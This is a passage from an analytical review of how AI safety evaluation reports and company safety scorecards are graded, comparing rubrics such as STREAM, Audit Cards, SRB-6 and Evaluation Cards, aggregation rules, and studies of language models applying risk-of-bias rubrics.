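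All three graders had helped to write STREAM. For most benchmarks, two of them graded independently, noted the passages that supported each judgement and wrote a short rationale. Only one grader did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because time was short. All three then met to review every judgement, and settled disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They then sent their grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

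This procedure is more careful than a single reading, but the paper gives no agreement statistic, so we can't tell how consistently other people would apply STREAM. Outside graders have to work out from the wording what each criterion means, which the people who wrote the rubric already know. Reed and colleagues write that some subjective judgement was unavoidable and that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their grades.

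They took the best grade that any of the three reports had achieved on each criterion. By that measure, the reports fully satisfied eight of 23 criteria, partially satisfied another eight, and missed seven. (The count is 23 rather than 28 apparently because alternatives, such as human and automated marking, share a line.) Since every report missed those seven, none met STREAM's standard for independent scrutiny.

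Individual benchmarks scored lower than this composite. The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude 4 report's best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

The companies' omissions differed. Each company reported results on a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report by adding information that another company included.

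No company gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues think security and commercial secrecy may explain some of these omissions, but they note that OpenAI had published a partly redacted question before. An example would have helped most with one of Anthropic's private tests, which had 33 questions on biological weapons, because readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

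Some of the omissions greatly affected what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same chart. Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test, but performing about as well as an expert would suggest a quite different level of risk from performing better than the last model.

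The o3 report is a less clear-cut case. OpenAI ran the virology test with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct choice. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the apparent lack of progress may have been an artefact of the easier format. However, OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

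These grades are direct evidence about safety reports, but only about their chemistry and biology benchmarks. They are also more than a year old. In 2025 the authors already had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, so a system card from late 2026 may not have the same gaps.

### Who did the testing, and on what terms

STREAM has no criterion on how a developer chose outside testers, what it paid them or what they had to agree to. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting format that includes these matters, drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. The format is designed for any formal evaluation, including red-teaming, so it is easier than STREAM to apply to open-ended evaluations, which may have no test items to count and no human baseline.

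An audit card has nine parts: three principles, which apply to the whole evaluation, and six features. Staufer and colleagues used these parts to score 20 reports, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers, government institutes and independent evaluators. For each part, a report received 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

| Part | What the report should explain | Mean score, out of 2 |
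|---|---|---|
| Principle: justifications | Why the testers chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Principle: assumptions | What they took for granted, such as how the test relates to the real world | 0.56 |
| Principle: limitations | What the findings cannot support | 1.30 |
| Feature: who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Feature: what | The system, the goal of the test and when the results will be out of date | 1.25 |
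| Feature: how | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Feature: access and resources | Access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Feature: integrity | How the developer selected and paid the testers, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Feature: review and communication | Independent review, and a way to request corrections | 1.10 |

Testers described what they did far more fully than the conditions under which they did it. Only 7 of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources. Only 3 gave details about tester selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and each of those scored 1, not 2. Even that count is generous, because the information tended to be about people hired to provide human baselines, not about the evaluators.

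All three were papers by developers. The reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored 0 on integrity, although independence is much of the reason for having outside evaluators. One interviewee explained that evaluators are short of time or believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work. Staufer and colleagues also found that only 8 of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for reporting on integrity, and only 2 for reporting on access. Practice may have changed since then, as the AEF-1 disclosure about SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra model contains information of this kind.

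Staufer and colleagues average the nine scores for each report, and these averages range from 0.22, for reports from Mistral and DeepSeek, to 1.44, for Google's paper on Gemini 1.5. Four documents from Google DeepMind range from 0.56 to 1.44, so knowing which company wrote a report is a poor way to predict how much it will disclose.

Averaging the scores has the same problem that led medical reviewers to give up quality scales. One of Apollo Research's reports averaged 1.22, among the higher scores, despite scoring 0 on who the testers were, on access and on integrity. A reader worried about conflicts of interest would learn nothing from the average. A score of 2 also doesn't mean that the testers did the right thing, because a report gets full marks for review if it openly states and justifies having no outside review.

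### When the answer is "unclear"

In STREAM and Audit Cards, a report scores 0 for information the developer did not disclose. Missing information is harder to score with a rubric for risk of bias, because researchers may have done a sound study and described it badly.

Rezaee (2026) faced this problem in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of whether language models can replace specialised machine-learning systems, such as those built for tables or molecules. Rezaee decided that Cochrane's tools would not transfer, because they assume a treatment with an effect, and devised a six-domain instrument, SRB-6. SRB-6 grades academic comparisons of learning systems, so its results are only indirect evidence about safety reports. But it is an attempt to bring the medical approach to AI research, and two of its domains, contamination and evaluative independence, matter just as much for system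 cards.

Rezaee rated 43 studies on every domain, which makes 258 ratings:

| Domain | Question | Low risk | High risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline adequacy | Did the researchers compare the system with a well-tuned specialised one? | 21 | 6 | 16 |
| Information parity | Did both systems have the same relevant information? | 12 | 4 | 27 |
| Budget parity | Did both have similar computing power, size or data, or did the researchers at least report these? | 4 | 2 | 37 |
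| Contamination control | Did the researchers address whether test questions were in the training data? | 4 | 1 | 38 |
| Construct validity | Did the measure test the property that the researchers claimed to test? | 15 | 4 | 24 |
| Evaluative independence | Did anyone other than the system's creators produce the evidence? | 26 | 17 | 0 |
| All domains | | 82 (32%) | 34 (13%) | 142 (55%) |

More than half of the ratings are "unclear", meaning that Rezaee could not establish the answer from the sources used for the review. He stresses that these ratings describe how researchers report their work, not its quality. A study rated "unclear" for contamination may have used an uncontaminated test.

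The number of "unclear" ratings also depends on how the domains are defined. A study is rated at high risk of contamination only if a later audit found contamination that its authors had missed. Few studies receive such an audit, so a study with a badly contaminated test will usually be rated "unclear", just like the clean ones. No study was rated "unclear" for evaluative independence, where the grader only has to check whether the evaluation and the system share authors.

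With so many "unclear" ratings, the true level of risk is largely unknown. One of the 43 studies (2%) was rated at high risk of contamination, but the figure would be 91% if every "unclear" study were also at high risk. Across all domains, the share of high-risk ratings could be between 13% and 68%. The five studies with a clear rating for contamination do little to narrow the range. Four of them are at low risk, but researchers who checked for contamination and found none have more reason to report it than those who never checked.

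An overall rating would hide more of the differences between studies. Rezaee does not give one, but if each study received the rating of its weakest domain, with "unclear" ranked between "low" and "high", at least 17 studies would be "high" because the only evaluation was by the system's creators. At most three could be "low", since only three had at least four low-risk domains and no high-risk one. All the others would be "unclear", whether they had one unclear domain or five.

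RoB 2 avoids some of this because its flowcharts turn "no information" into one of the three usual judgements. This gives readers a usable rating, but it depends on sensible assumptions about what researchers probably did when they didn't report it. There is little basis for such assumptions in AI evaluations, so keeping "unclear" as a separate rating is probably more honest, even if it is less useful.

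The three studies Rezaee rated highest were all either ablations, in which researchers remove part of a system to see whether it matters, or independent re-analyses. None of them introduced a new system. Rezaee sees this as support for his view that the most reliable evidence comes from studies designed for scrutiny. But he rated all the studies alone, so we don't know whether another grader would have picked the same three.

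### Signals without a grade

Reuel and colleagues do without grades altogether. Their Evaluation Cards cover public benchmark results of every kind, and software produces them automatically from existing databases. Each card has four signals:

- Reproducibility: a flag appears if basic settings needed to rerun the test are missing, with a list of what they are. For AI agents, the list also includes the plan and limits of the evaluation.
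- Reporting completeness: a score from 0 to 1 shows how much of a 28-field form has been filled in for the benchmark. The fields include its purpose, scoring and known limitations.
- Provenance: a label shows whether the developer or an outside party reported the result, and the card lists known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability: a flag appears if scores for the same model on the same test differ by more than 5% between set-ups or between reporting organisations.

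Developers did worst on the reproducibility signal. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported a result. The outside parties had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers had supplied none. Both groups reported on the same models and tests, so the difference cannot be explained by developers choosing tests that are harder to document. However, some of the difference could be due to settings that were reported in long PDFs but never copied into the databases.

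Outside checks were rare, as 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for random variation in the scores.

Reuel and colleagues assign no letter grades, pass marks or rankings, because they want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard. Readers can choose between a technical view, which lists the missing settings, and a plain-language summary. They weigh the signals themselves, so someone who wants to rerun a test can look at different signals on the same card from someone who wants to know whether a developer evaluated its own model. A regulator with 50 reports to read may find this less helpful than a single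 rating, and people can still rank benchmarks by the completeness score.

None of these instruments rates a whole company, as company scorecards do. They compare as follows:

| Instrument | What it grades | Scale | Missing information | Overall rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM version 1 | Disclosure about chemical and biological benchmarks in a model report | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion | Usually lowers the score for that criterion | No total, but a report must satisfy every criterion to reach the bar for independent scrutiny |
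| Audit Cards | Disclosure about the methods and circumstances of any formal evaluation | 0, 1 or 2 for each of nine parts | Lowers the score for that part | Yes, the mean of the nine scores |
| SRB-6 | Risk of bias in academic comparisons of learning systems | Low, high or unclear for each of six domains | Usually leads to "unclear" | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Documentation, source and comparability of public benchmark results | Flags and labels, plus a completeness score from 0 to 1 | Triggers a flag or lowers the completeness score | No |

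## How do separate judgements become one overall rating?

A rubric with an overall rating needs an aggregation rule to combine the domain judgements. RoB 2 normally uses the worst domain judgement as the overall rating, AMSTAR 2 lets certain items lower the rating more than others, and Audit Cards averages its scores. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two reports even when graders agree on every domain.

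### Four rules

Suppose a rubric has n domains, and graders give them scores s₁ to sₙ, each from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The weights w₁ to wₙ determine how much each domain counts, and they add up to 1.

| Rule | Overall rating | Can strength in one domain offset weakness in another? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ | Yes, at a rate that depends on the weights |
| Worst-domain rule | The lowest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ | No |
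| Critical-domain gate | 0 if any critical domain scores below a minimum; otherwise the weighted mean | Only if the weak domain is not critical |
| Threshold on the number of concerns | "Pass" if no more than k domains score below a chosen level; otherwise "fail" | No, but up to k weaknesses cost nothing |

The rules also depend on different assumptions about the scores. A mean makes sense only if the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. The worst-domain rule doesn't need that assumption, but it treats a 0 for baselines and a 0 for elicitation as equally bad.

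In an invented example, report A scores 2 in five domains and 0 in the sixth, while report B scores 1 in all six. All domains have equal weight, and the gate requires at least 1 in each critical domain.

| Rule | Report A | Report B | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.67 | 1.00 | A |
| Worst domain | 0 | 1 | B |
| Gate, if A's weak domain is critical | 0 | 1.00 | B |
| Gate, if A's weak domain is not critical | 1.67 | 1.00 | A |
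| Number of domains below 2 | 1 | 6 | A |
| Number of domains below 1 | 1 | 0 | B |

Changing the weights is a poor way to make the mean reflect a serious flaw. If A's weak domain has weight w, A's mean is 2(1 − w) and B's is still 1, so B overtakes A only if that one domain has more than half the total weight. Someone who thinks a certain flaw should give a report a low rating whatever its other scores needs a gate or the worst-domain rule.

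Whether one 0 should give report A a low overall rating depends on what the developer concluded. Suppose A scored 0 for elicitation because the testers gave the model one attempt and no tools. If the developer concluded that the model can't do the task, the report probably deserves a low rating, however good the work in the other five domains. But if the model did the task anyway and the developer concluded that it can, the weak elicitation hardly matters. A rubric with a fixed list of critical domains would treat these two reports alike.

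### How a rule spreads grading errors

Suppose a sound report deserves 2 in all six domains, and a grader wrongly gives each domain 0 with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability of getting all six right is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Under the worst-domain rule, one wrong 0 is enough to lower the overall rating, so the grader wrongly marks down about 47% of sound reports despite being right about 90% of the domains. The rate would be 27% with three domains and 72% with 12. Under this rule, adding domains to make a rubric more thorough therefore also makes it more likely that a sound report will be marked down.

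A grader's errors on the same report are probably not independent. A grader who never opens the appendix may misjudge elicitation, baselines and marking together. Such correlation concentrates the errors in fewer reports. In the extreme case, where the grader gets either all six domains wrong or none, the worst-domain rule marks down only 10% of sound reports.

For a case in between, suppose one report in five goes to a harsh grader who wrongly flags each domain with probability 0.3, and the other graders do so with probability 0.05. The average across reports is still 0.1.

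| Rule for marking a report down | Independent errors | One harsh grader in five | All six wrong or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any domain has a flag | 47% | 39% | 10% |
| Either of two critical domains has a flag | 19% | 18% | 10% |
| At least two domains have a flag | 11% | 14% | 10% |

Correlation helps the worst-domain rule here but slightly hurts the rule that needs two flags, because a harsh grader often supplies both. (If errors avoided each other, so that no report ever had two, the worst-domain rule would mark down 60% of sound reports, but it is hard to think of a reason why graders would behave like that.)

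The rule that needs two flags misses more real problems, although it looks better in this table. Suppose a report has one serious flaw, which the grader overlooks with probability 0.1, and errors are independent. The worst-domain rule marks the report down 94% of the time, sometimes only because of a wrong flag in another domain. The rule that needs two flags marks it down only 38% of the time, and always needs at least one wrong flag in another domain to do so.

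Taking the mean reduces the effect of any one grading error, but also of any one real failure. A single 0 lowers an otherwise perfect report from 2.00 to 1.67, whether the 0 is wrong or, as in report A, correct.

### "Not reported" and "not applicable"

Every rule needs a score for each domain, and sometimes there isn't one. If the developer did not report the information, the grader can count it as a 0, give a middle score, leave the domain out or show the range of possible results. Suppose that the developer of report A says nothing about the domain in which the report would have scored 0:

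| Treatment of the missing domain | Mean | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Give it 1 | 1.83 | 1 |
| Leave it out | 2.00 | 2 |
| Show the range | 1.67 to 2.00 | 0 to 2 |

Leaving an unclear domain out of the overall rating lets a report get a perfect rating by omitting information, while scoring the domain 0 penalises careful work that was badly reported. Giving a range of possible ratings is the most honest option but also the least convenient, especially under the worst-domain rule, where the range may cover the entire scale. Rezaee's many "unclear" ratings led to very wide ranges for this reason.

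"Not applicable" is a different case because the developer has nothing to report. For example, a domain about how people marked written answers does not apply to a multiple-choice test. Suppose this domain does not apply to report B, which scores 1 in each of the other five. B's mean is 1.00 if the grader leaves the domain out, 0.83 if it counts as 0, and 1.17 if B gets full marks for it. Leaving it out is normally right, because choosing a suitable test should neither raise nor lower a developer's rating.

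When one of the six domains is left out as inapplicable, each remaining domain counts for a fifth of the mean instead of a sixth. Under the worst-domain rule, the report also has fewer chances to fail, and the rate of wrongly marked-down reports in the earlier example falls from 47% to 41%. Reports with different numbers of applicable domains are therefore not quite comparable. The grader should decide whether a domain applies and give a reason, because otherwise a developer could call any awkward domain inapplicable.

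### The AI Safety Index

The best-known overall ratings in AI safety are for companies and their safety policies. These ratings can show how aggregation rules behave on real grades, but they are only indirect evidence about evaluation reports.

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts read the evidence, gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall rating. The existential safety domain, which includes companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, has four indicators but counts as much as the information sharing domain, which has ten.

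Only one of the six domains, risk assessment, is mainly about how companies evaluate their models. A company that improved from F to C+ in that domain would raise its overall score by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

The published domain grades make it possible to apply the worst-domain rule instead:

| Company | Average score | Published grade | Grade of the worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
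| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety is the lowest or joint-lowest domain for all nine companies, so under the worst-domain rule each company's overall rating would just be its existential safety grade. Meta and Mistral would both get an F, although Meta did better in every other domain. With the mean, however, a high grade can offset a low one. The experts gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety and a B+ for information sharing, and a reader who saw only its overall C+ wouldn't know about the D+.

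Converting scores into letters can also exaggerate small differences and hide larger ones. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and the scorecard shows a C with a downward arrow. (OpenAI still has a C+ elsewhere in the July report.) If five experts grade a domain, one expert changing one grade from B to C is enough to lower the overall score by 0.03. The panel had also changed between editions, and the domain on current harms had two new indicators, so the lower letter is very weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse. In the July scorecard, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same letter although their scores are 0.27 points apart. Most readers see only the letters, as in the summary in Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even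 as capabilities grow* (2026).

The letter grades are unevenly spaced. On the US grade-point scale that the institute uses, most steps are worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from D- to F is worth 0.7. An expert's choice between D- and F therefore affects the average about twice as much as a choice between B and B-.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice in its Index, since companies control what they disclose. It sends companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, and five of the nine replied. Not replying can lower a company's grades in two ways, because replying is itself an indicator under information sharing and because it gives the experts more evidence for the other domains. The experts also disagreed about what missing evidence means. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while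 others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. The institute averages their grades, so a middling score in that domain might mean that the experts agreed or that they read the same lack of evidence in opposite ways.

### SaferAI's ratings and other scorecards

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, used a much more fixed method. Working for SaferAI, a French risk management nonprofit, they graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies. These policies explain how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The rubric has 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%. A dimension's score is usually the weighted mean of its criteria, and the overall score is the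 unweighted mean of the four dimensions.

For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues take the higher of two scores instead of the mean. A company with weak internal evaluations can still get full marks if it commits to robust evaluations by outsiders. This is the opposite of the worst-domain rule, and it makes sense where either approach would achieve the same aim.

A practice that the framework does not mention gets 0%. Hedged promises, such as "we may consider", score lower than firm ones. Giving 0% for an omission is easier to defend here than for an evaluation report, because a framework exists to make commitments and an unwritten commitment is of little use to outsiders. But Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong practices and a brief document could score lower than one with weaker practices and a detailed document.

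The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 51%. The top and middle of the ranking depend partly on the aggregation rule:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 21% |
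| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 5% |

OpenAI would overtake Anthropic under the worst-domain rule because OpenAI's scores are more even. The order of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on the weights. If risk treatment counted for 40% and each of the other dimensions for 20%, Google DeepMind would score 21.6% and Meta 21.0%. Neither set of weights is obviously better, so the published order of these two companies means very little.

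When an earlier release of the ratings came out, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta in October 2024. Google DeepMind responded that the ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account. This was deliberate. Stelling and colleagues explain that the first edition covered all public documents, including system cards and research, and that they then narrowed the scope to safety frameworks. Some of Google DeepMind's fall may therefore be due to the change in scope.

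SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the 2025 scores are no longer current. They also predate Anthropic's new framework of February 2026. They still show how the method works.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that scores companies on their efforts to avert extreme risks, also uses a weighted mean and publishes its weights. In July 2025 Anthropic came first with 27%. It scored 68% for boosting safety research, which had a weight of 14%, and more than a third of its total came from that category. It scored only 3% each for preventing scheming and preparing for extreme security, which together had 33% of the weight. Under the worst-domain rule, Google DeepMind would have come first with 4%, ahead of Anthropic with 3% and OpenAI with 0%.

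In 2024 GovAI, a research organisation, proposed a rubric for safety frameworks that is less detailed than SaferAI's. It has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete, and a grader gives each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Seven letters are few enough for a reader to take in without an overall rating. GovAI suggests applying the rubric through surveys, audits, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade, see each other's answers and then revise their own. The proposal does not include grades for actual companies, so there are no results to compare with SaferAI's.

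Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't specify which practices would satisfy them. Their 65 narrower criteria reduce that problem, but 65 scores are too many for most readers, so someone has to choose weights and combine the scores.

### Fixed rules and overrides

The main argument for a fixed rule is that readers can check it. Stelling and colleagues publish a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. They also publish the weights, so a reader who disagrees with one score can change it and recalculate the total. A fixed rule also makes it easier to compare results from year to year, as long as the scope stays the same.

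A fixed rule also leaves less room for favouritism. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the safety framework of G42, which came third with 24%. If the graders chose the weights before they saw the scores, nobody could later pick weights to suit G42. But the rule doesn't stop graders from marking individual criteria generously, and that marking involves most of the judgement. The published reasoning protects against this better, because readers can compare what G42 and other companies got credit for.

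The argument for letting graders override a rule is that the people who write it can't foresee every case. In the AI Safety Index, four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmark results, and one is the company's record of major safety incidents. With equal weights, a company with a terrible incident record and full marks on everything else would lose only a ninth of the points. The experts were free to give incidents more weight, and the Future of Life Institute reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with strong benchmark results.

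The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much weight each expert gave to incidents. It acknowledges that letting experts choose the weights can conflict with consistency across experts and domains. It also makes it hard to tell whether two experts disagree about the facts or only about what matters.

RoB 2 lets graders change a proposed judgement for an individual domain if they give a reason, and the same compromise could work for the overall rating of an AI evaluation report. The rubric's rule would give report A a mean of 1.67. A grader could then lower the rating because the one weak domain is elicitation and the developer claims that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If readers can see the original figure, the new rating and the reason, they can reject the change without regrading the report. The rubric's designers can also count the overrides,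 and if graders keep lowering ratings for this reason, elicitation should probably become a critical domain for that kind of claim.

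## Do language models grade consistently when they apply a rubric?

A language model can grade a long report quickly and for very little money, so someone with 50 reports to read might prefer one to a team of experts. But the grades are useful only if they are reasonably consistent, and there are four kinds of consistency to check:

1. Repeated runs: does the same model give the same grade when it reads the same report again? Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nobody has changed the report or the instructions.
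2. Different models: do two models give the same report the same grade?
3. Models and people: does the model's grade match the one a trained person would give?
4. A model's own ratings: does its overall rating follow from its own domain judgements, and do those follow from its answers to the criteria?

A grader can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that rated every report "some concerns" would be perfectly repeatable but useless. In the invented virology report, the elicitation domain has two criteria. A model might correctly answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, then rate the domain "low risk", although the rubric's rule gives "some concerns". If it makes the same mistake every time, repeated runs won't reveal it.

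### The AI Transparency Atlas

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) describes the closest thing to a working LLM grader for AI evaluation reports. The system scores the completeness of AI models' public documentation, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. It does not grade the soundness of the tests.

The rubric has eight weighted sections:

| Section | Weight | Items with the most weight |
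|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception, 4% each |
| Critical risk | 20% | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, 5%; cyber risk, 5% |
| Model details | 15% | Architecture, 4% |
| Model data | 15% | Training dataset, 7% |
| Intended use | 10% | Primary intended uses, 5% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Three items, 2% each |
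| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware, 2%; software, 2% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | A single item |

Mamirov and colleagues gave safety more weight so that the total would reflect the gaps that matter most for governance. But red-teaming results count for only 1%, a quarter of the weight given to the model's architecture, so a developer could leave out its expert red-teaming and hardly lower its score.

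For each item, software writes search queries and collects passages from public sources. Three language models read the passages separately and label the documentation "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The software takes the majority label for each item and combines the results using the weights. Language models suit this job better than keyword search because developers use such different headings. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 section names in the documentation they examined, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

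Grading 50 models cost less than $3 in total. Documentation from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers' documentation scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deception, a combined 148 of a possible 200.

Mamirov and colleagues report almost no validation, so it is hard to know how far to trust these scores. Running the system on many types of model shows only that it can produce a score for each type, though they write that this demonstrated its robustness. They don't compare the labels with human ones, repeat any runs, or say how often the three language models agreed. The majority vote also hides disagreement, since 2–1 and 3–0 votes give the same label. With three labels available, the three models could each choose a different one, and the paper gives no rule for that case.

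The text of the *Atlas* describes 23 subsections, but its table of weights has 36, so another team would not know which list to use. Mamirov and colleagues also don't name the three language models they used as graders, which might be one model used three times. Under STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues require a developer to name any model that marks test answers, so a developer that gave only as much detail as the *Atlas* would get no points on that criterion.

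A score could also change between runs because the search returns different passages. The language models receive only those passages, so "absent" may mean that the search missed something. A fair test of consistency would first repeat the grading with the same passages, then repeat the whole process with a new search.

### No direct test on safety evaluation reports

No published study seems to have tested language models on any of the four kinds of consistency when they grade AI safety evaluation reports. The *Atlas* shows that people have started to use models for a similar task, but not how well the models do it.

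The nearest study that compares models with people is about AI policy. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a language model scored the similarity of policy documents on a list of activities, using a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores differed from the human scores by between 1 and 2 points on average, which is a large difference on that scale.

The paper suggests that the model may have lacked examples or a detailed scoring rubric, so the result could be quite different with better instructions. It describes agreement among the human scores as high, but agreement varied by activity. For "AI Safety Evaluation and Red-Teaming", the three people gave one pair of documents a 5, a 4 and a 3. The paper recommends that people use the system to draft summaries and find possible differences, then review the output themselves.

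### ROBoto2 and the grading of medical trials

Medicine has better data because experts have already graded many trials with RoB 2. This evidence is still indirect, since trial reports have a more predictable structure than system cards. A model may also have seen many discussions of RoB 2 during training, which would not be true of a new rubric for AI evaluations.

In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) built a web tool in which a language model proposes answers to RoB 2's signalling questions and a person accepts or changes them. They also released a dataset of 521 reports on trials in children. Experts graded 245 of these by hand and 276 with the tool's help. The team tested four models on the 245 hand-graded reports, treating "yes" and "probably yes" as the same answer, and likewise "no" and "probably no".

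Three of the models could read a full report at once. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Domain | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Deviations from intended treatment | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
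| Selection of the reported result | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| All questions | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

In the bottom row, GPT-4o's score for all questions is no higher than its lowest domain score, and Claude's is clearly below its lowest. A simple average over the same questions would fall between the lowest and highest domain scores, so the team must have calculated the overall and domain scores differently. The comparison between domains is probably more informative than the overall score.

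All the models did well on randomisation, where the answer is often in the text. They did worst on selection of the reported result, which may require knowledge of documents outside the report. An AI evaluation rubric would also mix these two kinds of question. A model can look for the name of the tested version in a system card, but the card may not show that the developer ran four versions of a test and published the most reassuring result.

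Scores also depended on how much text the model was given. Claude scored 0.60 when given only the passage that seemed most relevant and 0.71 when given the full report. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fourth model, fell from 0.58 with one passage to 0.53 with five.

The experts disagreed with each other, so a model could not have matched all of them perfectly. Two of them answered 440 signalling questions about 20 trials, and their kappa was 0.40. Both used the tool, which showed them the same suggestions from the model, and this could have raised their agreement.

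Differences on individual questions added up to a large difference in overall ratings. People rated 47 of the 276 trials graded with the tool at high risk of bias. When the model's answers went through the flowcharts without human correction, 101 trials came out at high risk. The model gave more unfavourable answers, and a single unfavourable answer can be enough to put a whole trial at high risk. The model could not have broken RoB 2's rules for combining answers, because software applied the flowcharts.

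These results are now old. The newest of the four models came out in 2024, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Chintalapati and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models might do better, but they still recommend keeping people involved. Their experts replaced 42.4% of the answers the model suggested.

### Do models follow the rubric's own rules?

ROBoto2 uses software to apply the flowcharts, but a user who pastes a report and a rubric into a chatbot will probably let the model do every step. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 626 results from 201 trials. For each result, ten models answered the 22 signalling questions, judged each domain and gave an overall rating.

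The researchers then tested whether each model followed RoB 2 by applying the tool's flowcharts to the model's own answers. If the flowchart gave "high risk" and the model had written "some concerns", they counted an inconsistency. In the earlier example about exercise and sleep, grader B answered "probably yes" to the last question on measurement. A model that gave that answer and rated the domain "some concerns" would fail this test even if most experts would agree with its rating, because the test doesn't measure whether the model is right about the trial.

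The table shows six of the ten models. The second column covers questions that apply only after certain earlier answers. A model should mark these questions "not applicable" otherwise.

| Model | Skipped questions correctly | Domain judgement matched own answers | Overall rating matched worst domain | Every step consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
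| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 0% |

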